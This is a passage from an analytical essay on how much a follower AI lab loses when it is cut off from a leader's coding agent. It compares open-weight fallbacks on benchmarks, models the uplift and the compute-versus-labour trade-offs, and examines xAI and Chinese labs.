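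The gap in scores can also widen while the lag in time hardly changes. At the start of September, Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Later that month, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while MiMo-V2.6-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored about 44 to 46. Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that by late November Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 18 points, 65 to 47.

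The gap widened partly because the index added tests that the Chinese models did badly on, but some of the widening is real, because Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 were both large improvements. Raschka's lag barely reflects these improvements, since it depends on when a closed model first reached the open model's score, and a new closed model does not change that date. A lab that had just lost access to Fable 5.2 would be affected by the wider gap immediately.

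### Coding and research tests

Neither index mainly measures the ability to build AI. Coding makes up only a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Moonshot published a wider set of results alongside K3.1 Pro, and ITHome reproduces them. The table lists the coding and research tests from that set, with the best score among Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

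| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | Best of the three closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7 | 41.8 | 66.4 (Opus 5.5) |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.5 | 66.9 | 74.2 (Opus 5.5) |
| SWE Marathon v1.1 | 51.7 | 42.5 | 46.3 (Opus 5.5) |
| Program Bench | 31.5 | 19.0 | 65.0 (Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 68.1 (Astra) |
| PostTrain Bench v1.2 | 36.5 | 34.5 | 44.6 (Fable 5.1) |

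On the first three tests, which all cover software, a lab would lose no measurable performance by switching to Kimi. On Program Bench, another coding test, Kimi scores less than half as high as Opus 5.5. PostTrain Bench, in which agents post-train another model, most resembles a follower's own research, and Kimi scores 18% lower than Fable 5.1 on it. Kimi's lead over GLM-5.3 also shrinks from 24 points on Terminal-Bench to two points on PostTrain Bench. Skill at terminal work evidently doesn't translate directly into skill at AI research, so a lab should be careful about choosing its fallback by coding scores.

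Moonshot also describes a project in which K3.1 Pro taught a simulated human body to walk. At first, the figure collapsed within seconds. Over 167 missions, the model analysed results, diagnosed problems and revised the controller until the figure could walk for 11.2 seconds. When changes to the reward did not improve the arm movements, the model stopped adjusting the reward and tested how the simulator behaved. Research agents need this kind of judgement, but this is one internal test that Moonshot chose to show.

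Public scores probably overstate how good open models are. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can train its model on tasks that closely imitate a public test. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests they had compiled, but their firm still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and finds that public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. If that still holds, a four-month lag on public tests could mean a lag of nearly eight months on work that no developer has seen.

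Agent Arena, which uses no fixed questions, gives a similar result. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but thirteenth overall. It ranked fourth among open models by the share of sessions in which users confirmed that the agent had finished the task. Users bring easier and more varied work than a lab's engineers would, so this ranking is also an imperfect guide to how well these agents would work in a lab.

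Private tests can also understate what open models can do. People who keep their questions secret usually send them to hosting companies that promise to store nothing, and some of these hosts run the models badly. A lab that carefully sets up the model itself may get better results, and it can also fine-tune the model and adjust the harness, which the testers don't do. In Moonshot's comparison, the closed models ran with their safeguards on, so a weaker model answered some requests, but the same would happen to a paying customer.

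### What a cutoff costs

Suppose a follower has an uplift of 2.0 with the leader's agent and 1.8 with an open-weight one. If it has to switch to the open-weight agent, work that took a month will take 2.0 / 1.8 = 1.11 months, or about three days longer. Over a year, the follower will make 21.6 months of progress instead of 24.

Both uplifts are invented, and the result depends on how far the fallback lags behind the best tool. If a four-month lag lowers the uplift from 2.0 to 1.8, the best tool's uplift must be growing by about 2.7% a month. The same rate can be used to calculate how much uplift is lost at other lags.

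| Lag of the fallback | Uplift | Time for a month's work | Progress lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.85 | 1.08 months | 1.8 months |
| 4 months | 1.80 | 1.11 months | 2.4 months |
| 6 months | 1.71 | 1.17 months | 3.5 months |
| 9 months | 1.58 | 1.27 months | 5.1 months |

A rough check against published estimates suggests a somewhat larger slowdown. Epoch AI's four months corresponded to eight points on its index. Cunningham and colleagues estimated 9% a point, so eight points is a factor of two in research effort. If that factor applies to output per person, the cube-root rule gives a factor of 1.26 in research pace, so a month's work would take 1.26 months. This estimate is probably too high, because the 9% rests on engineers' own reports.

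The table does not separate short tasks from long ones, and a weaker agent is probably at the greatest disadvantage on long tasks. Mozilla calculates that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can, and that both are good enough for tasks under eight hours. The 1.74 figure assumes that open models lag by 4.4 months and that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If it doubles every four months, as other estimates suggest, the same lag gives a factor of 2.1.

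Let *q* be the share of the work, by the time it would take without AI, that is too long for the fallback. Suppose that the fallback still gives an uplift of 1.8 on everything else but only 1.2 on this part, where people have to split up the jobs and check more often. A month's work then takes

2.0 × ((1 − *q*)/1.8 + *q*/1.2) months.

If a quarter of the work is in that category, it takes 1.25 months, and the lab loses 4.8 months of progress in a year. If half is, it takes 1.39 months, and the lab loses 6.7 months of progress in a year. So a lab that uses its agent mostly for short repairs may hardly notice the change, while one that has its agent run whole experiments could lose more than a quarter of its speed with the same fallback.

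Mozilla also finds that the length of tasks open models can complete is growing faster than it is for closed models, doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in under a year. This extrapolation is weak evidence, because METR's tests are unreliable for the longest tasks and Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but it does suggest that the gap on long tasks will not necessarily keep growing.

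If access is cut off without notice, the lab also suffers a one-time loss at the start. A month without any AI while it sets up the fallback sets the lab back as much as five months of the steady loss at an uplift of 1.8. Keeping a tested open model ready takes only some engineering time and a few terabytes of storage, so it is a worthwhile precaution for a lab that depends on a rival.

### Another vendor, or the lab's own model

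For a lab that loses access to one commercial coding agent, another is often a better substitute than an open model. In Artificial Analysis' July results for coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 80, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code 77, Grok 4.5 in Grok Build 76, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in the independent harness Opencode 69. A lab that lost Claude that month could have moved to Codex and, on this measure, lost nothing. Switching has also become common. Mint reports that companies now use a variety of models, including cheap Chinese ones for some tasks.

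A follower's second vendor is usually another leader with much the same contract terms. Whatever worried the first vendor, such as the follower's new owner in China or its sudden success with customers, could also worry the second. If both refuse to supply it, the follower needs open-weight coding agents at the same time as every other lab in its position.

The lab's own model carries no such risk, and followers train large models anyway. OpenAI's move to Codex is the best example of a lab replacing a competitor's tool with its own and then doing much of its research with it. xAI's Grok 4.5 came within a point of Claude Fable 5 about six months after xAI's engineers lost access to Claude. But xAI had rich owners, Cursor's data and, reportedly, Claude's answers to train on. Meta scored eight points below Fable 5 despite an enormous budget.

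| Fallback | Quality in 2026 | Who could take it away | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leader's agent | About equal | The other leader | Fees, much as before |
| An open-weight agent | Three months or more behind | Nobody, once the lab has the files | Chips or hosting, and adapting it |
| The lab's own agent | From nearly equal to well behind | Nobody | Training the model and building the harness |

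A follower can post-train an open model on its own work, which avoids the cost of pretraining. Kimi's licence allows this as long as the result stays inside the lab. But the tool still builds on another lab's progress, and when the next open model comes out, the follower must either repeat the post-training or keep the older base.

### Whether new weights will keep coming

Companies publish weights because it suits them, and they can stop. Alibaba already offers some models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an API, according to Epoch AI's data. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April, then released an open version called Muse Spark Open. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* describes the open release as an attempt to regain lost ground. A company that is behind gains users and attention by giving its model away,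 and has less to lose. If Moonshot took the lead, it would have the same reasons as Anthropic to keep its best model's weights private.

Outsiders could not easily continue this work without these companies. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. A lab can fine-tune Kimi, but Moonshot has not published enough for it to rebuild the model or train a successor.

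Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so either the US or the Chinese government could restrict American labs' access to them. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban and decided against it. A future ban might forbid American labs to use even the Chinese weights they had already downloaded, and a large company can't secretly run its research on an illegal model. The Chinese government might also decide to keep its best models in the country. The American alternatives are weaker. Amazon Ergo trails K3.1 Pro by about three months on Raschka's measure, and Muse Spark Open scored below Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 on an older version of Terminal-Bench.

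Chip controls can also slow the supply of open-weight models. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, and TechNode reports that Huawei's systems can already run K3.1 Pro. But running a model takes much less computing power than training the next one.

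The fallback is also vulnerable to limits on distillation. If Chinese labs owe part of their progress to training on American models' answers, the leaders' new protections slow the development of open-weight agents as well as the labs that might need them. Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow to nine months if distillation becomes harder. That is a journalist's projection, and Lambert would presumably expect a smaller effect. In the table above, a lag of nine months instead of four roughly doubles the setback from a cutoff.

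None of this affects weights that a lab has already downloaded. The K3 licence has no clause that lets Moonshot end it, and no company can recall files from other people's machines. But a downloaded model falls behind as newer tools improve. Suppose no better open model appears for a year after the cutoff, and the uplift from the best tool on sale keeps growing by 2.7% a month. That uplift would go from 2.0 to about 2.7 while the downloaded model's stayed at 1.8, so work that takes a month with the newest tool would take the cut-off lab about a month and a half. The lab would still work almost twice as fast as it would without AI, and its own post-training might close some of the gap.

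## What a follower still needs besides the tools

A lab with a good agent, rented or downloaded, still has to turn the agent's work into a better model. Conversion, the fourth of the five claims, holds if the same tools speed up a follower's research about as much as the leader's. This was an assumption in the earlier example, where both labs got an uplift of 3 from the same tool. But a follower uses the tool with its own computing power, data, methods and staff, and may have less of each.

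### Computing power for experiments

Labs use computing power to run their agents, test ideas and train the finished model. A follower that rents its agents can run them on the seller's chips, but it still has to find chips for its experiments and training runs.

Labs spend most of their research computing money on experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of this money at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese labs. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

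A follower that can learn from the leaders what works should need fewer experiments, and so should spend a larger share of its computing budget on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share would drop towards Z.ai's without its video models. There is therefore little evidence that followers can skip the experiments, and they have far less money to run them. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, while Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million in the latest twelve months for which Denain and Wu had usable data.

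Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much labs spend on running agents for research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company would use 5–10% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If that guess is roughly right, a lab that buys agents without adding chips for experiments will soon have more ideas than it can test.

### Data, methods and judgement

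Economists disagree about how much data limits progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite both an earlier study that found data unlikely to become a bottleneck and Beren Millidge of Zyphra, who argues that most progress in algorithms is progress in data. Cleaning pretraining text seems to give a one-time gain, whereas agents may be able to help build the practice tasks that later training needs. But agents can't supply records of how people work, like the ones xAI got from Cursor.

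Methods spread more easily than data. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. A lab that knew exactly how a new model worked on the day it came out would still need perhaps three months to train its own. The leaders also get ideas from the followers' papers.

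It is harder to buy a substitute for people who choose problems well. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that standard economic models treat many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one. Taken literally, this means that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to a follower that hopes to replace an exceptional researcher with thousands of mediocre agents.

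### When more labour can replace computing power

How much a lab gains from extra labour depends on whether labour can replace computing power. Researchers can avoid some experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run, or by testing ideas on a small model first. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when a lab can easily replace one input with the other. When it is zero, the two inputs only work in fixed proportions.

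With an elasticity of 1, if output varies as labour to the power 0.4 and computing power stays fixed, ten times the labour gives 10^0.4, or about 2.5, times the output. That is slightly more than the 2.2 times given by the cube-root rule used earlier. If computing power is a strict bottleneck, ten times the labour adds almost no output.

For other elasticities, let *L* be labour, *K* computing power and σ the elasticity. A standard formula for research output is

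(0.6 × *K*^*r* + 0.4 × *L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/σ.

The table applies it to a leader and a follower with equal staff, where the follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power. Both get an agent that multiplies their labour by ten. The last two columns show how many times faster the leader's research goes than the follower's.

| Elasticity | Leader's speed-up | Follower's speed-up | Leader's advantage before | Leader's advantage after |
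|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.61 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.89 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2.58 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Below 1, the tool helps the leader more, because the follower quickly runs out of computing power to test what its agents produce. Above 1, the follower gains more, because labour can now replace the computing power it lacked. At exactly 1, both labs get the same speed-up, but the leader is still four times as fast. Equal tools therefore don't give equal progress at any of these values, although the two labs come fairly close at 2.58.

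### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the highest elasticity in the table, 2.58, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They reasoned that when chips become cheaper relative to wages, a lab that can easily substitute between chips and employees will buy many more chips per employee. Their data were 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

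Their other calculation counts experiments instead of chips. As the largest models grow, a near-full-size experiment takes more computing power, so the same chips can run fewer of them. Chips became much cheaper over the period, but the cost of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. This calculation gives an elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make computing power a strict bottleneck.

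There are reasons to distrust both calculations. If the number of chips were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the first calculation should have made no difference, but it reversed the result. The second calculation depends on poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing at every lab, which implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Denain and Wu later estimated that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, which shows how uncertain this ratio is. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio were constant, but a changing ratio could badly distort it.

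The 2.58 estimate is also sensitive to data and method, falling to about 1.5 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating chip prices. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 means the leader gains more from the tool than the follower does.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The best test would be for a lab to randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets. As an easier alternative, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

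Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61 is no better measured. It comes from a model of how AI automates the economy, and it describes how well research tasks can replace one another, not how well labour can replace experiments. Its row in the table assumes the same figure holds for both. His whole range, 0 to 0.83, falls on the side that favors the leader.

### How many agents a lab can afford

Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, but it is clear about the computing power that runs agents. A better tool can do a larger share of AI research tasks, but if the lab's budget for running agents stays the same, the same amount of agent labour has to cover more tasks.

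Let *L* be the labour of a lab's staff and *X* the labour of the agents it can afford to run, both counted in researchers. Once the tool can do a share *X*/(*L* + *X*) of the tasks, the lab's capacity is *L* + *X*, and extending the tool to more tasks doesn't increase it. A follower that can afford one agent-researcher per staff member reaches this limit when the tool can do half the tasks, and its capacity is then twice that of its staff alone. A leader that can afford nine per staff member reaches the limit when the tool can do 90% of the tasks.

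With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, the leader's capacity is about 4.2 times that of its staff when the tool can do half the tasks, and ten times when it can do 90%. The follower's capacity stays at twice that of its staff throughout, even though it bought the same tool. The follower gains more only if agents become cheaper to run or it spends more on them. This is a second way lead amplification can happen, and it doesn't require the leader to keep anything secret.

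Epoch AI makes a similar point more cautiously. In April 2026, it thought the leaders' ability to run more of the best models was perhaps noticeable but "not game-changing", and it expected that to change within a few years.

### xAI: many chips, few staff

xAI shows what happened to one lab that had plenty of chips and used a leader's tool. Its engineers wrote code with Claude until January 2026, and some reportedly continued through personal accounts and a reseller until May. It nevertheless fell behind in coding.

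The clearest shortage was of people. Huxiu's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026), an article about SpaceX's contracts to rent out computing power, reports that xAI's pretraining team shrank from more than 20 people to fewer than five in the year to mid-May. xAI's coding project had at least four heads within a few months, and eight of the company's co-founders left. Someone also deleted important training data by accident. A coding agent can speed up an engineer's work, but it can't do much for a team that keeps losing its leader.

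That spring, SpaceX began renting out chips it had bought to build Grok. Colossus 1, the data centre Anthropic rents, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 more. By late November, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that such rentals brought in more than half of SpaceX's income.

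The rentals suggest that xAI had more chips than it could use well. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who saw the Anthropic deal as a blow to the idea that Grok would remain a frontier model. There are other explanations:

- Colossus 1 was hard to train on. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays in the links to its other data centres.
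- xAI no longer needed it. Musk said training had already moved to Colossus 2, in a post that Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes.
- Few people used Grok, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic turns to Elon Musk-owned SpaceX for AI compute* suggests as a reason for the spare capacity.
- SpaceX wanted income before selling shares to the public. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, thinks this played a part, along with a real shortage of computing power elsewhere and SpaceX's skill at building data centres.

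Mismatched chips can't fully explain the rentals, because Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs* reports that Google's contract mainly covers the newer Colossus 2. Another AI company, Reflection, also rents chips there.

xAI was also less rich in chips than its data centres made it look. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that it probably had the least computing power of the five leading labs in 2025. So the case doesn't show that a lab with a leader's chips and a leader's tools will still fall behind. It is better evidence that a lab can waste much of the computing power it has.

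xAI's later recovery in coding points the same way. By the time Grok 4.5 nearly matched Claude Fable 5, xAI had gained Cursor's data and the help of its engineers, though it had also moved its training to better chips. Data and people were probably part of what it had been missing.

Anthropic had the opposite problem, with an excellent agent but too few chips to run it. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to serve its customers, where mixed chips matter less. xAI could presumably have run thousands of research agents there too, but it had no agent as good as Claude, and customers can't download Claude to run on their own chips.

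### Chinese labs: skilled staff, fewer chips

Chinese labs have strong researchers and publish many of their methods, but have far fewer advanced chips than the American leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. American export controls limit what these labs can buy, and China's own chipmakers are behind.

The best Chinese models have nevertheless stayed within several months of the leaders on public tests. DeepSeek has developed methods that save computing power, and Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1. The o1 figure is a guess, but if the ratio is even roughly right, good researchers can make up for a large shortage of chips.

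Skill is only one possible explanation. These labs may owe part of their progress to American models, through distillation or unauthorised use. They may also have more computing power than they appear to, since companies can rent chips abroad or smuggle them in. And public tests may overstate how good their models are.

Epoch AI concluded that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably couldn't catch up even by combining better ideas, copied methods and training on the answers of the leaders' models. A method closes the gap only if it helps the follower much more than the leaders, and most methods help both. Training on the leading models' answers does favor followers, and Epoch AI guesses that it could narrow the gap severalfold, but not tenfold.

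Lower pay may also weaken the followers' advantage in staff. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

The shortage also forces labs to use less familiar hardware. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) found ByteDance advertising for engineers who know Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend, although the company still runs models on Nvidia chips. Z.ai says in its advertisement that it trained an image model entirely on domestic chips. Coding agents may be particularly useful for moving programs to new chips, because the task is well defined and has a clear test of success. An agent that makes idle chips usable gives a lab more computing power as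 well as more labour.

### Whether followers gain more

Agents could also supply some of the know-how that followers lack. A researcher at a large lab can ask a colleague who has seen the same training failure. A small lab may have no such colleague, so an agent that can diagnose the failure is more useful there. Agents already seem to replace some advice from colleagues at OpenAI. They may also help a young lab more because its code is mostly new.

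Anthropic's test of research decisions somewhat supports the idea that weaker researchers gain more, since Claude's suggestions won 64% of the time against poor human choices and about 20% of the time against strong ones. Suppose a follower's researchers choose poorly in 40% of their decisions and a leader's in 20%. Claude would then have the better suggestion for about 38% of the follower's decisions and 29% of the leader's.

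The difference is modest, and it is probably too favorable to the follower. All the decisions came from people at Anthropic, who may make different mistakes from researchers elsewhere. More importantly, the follower's researchers would have to recognise which suggestions to accept. If they accepted every one, they would often replace a good choice with a worse one, and telling the two apart takes the same judgement they were short of.

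An agent's know-how also can't remove every limit a follower faces. Better advice can let labour replace some computing power by saving a follower from running useless experiments, but the follower still needs computing power to train the final model. The leader also controls what its agent can help with. Anthropic has already reduced some of Fable 5.2's abilities in AI development, so the agent may be weakest where a follower most needs help.
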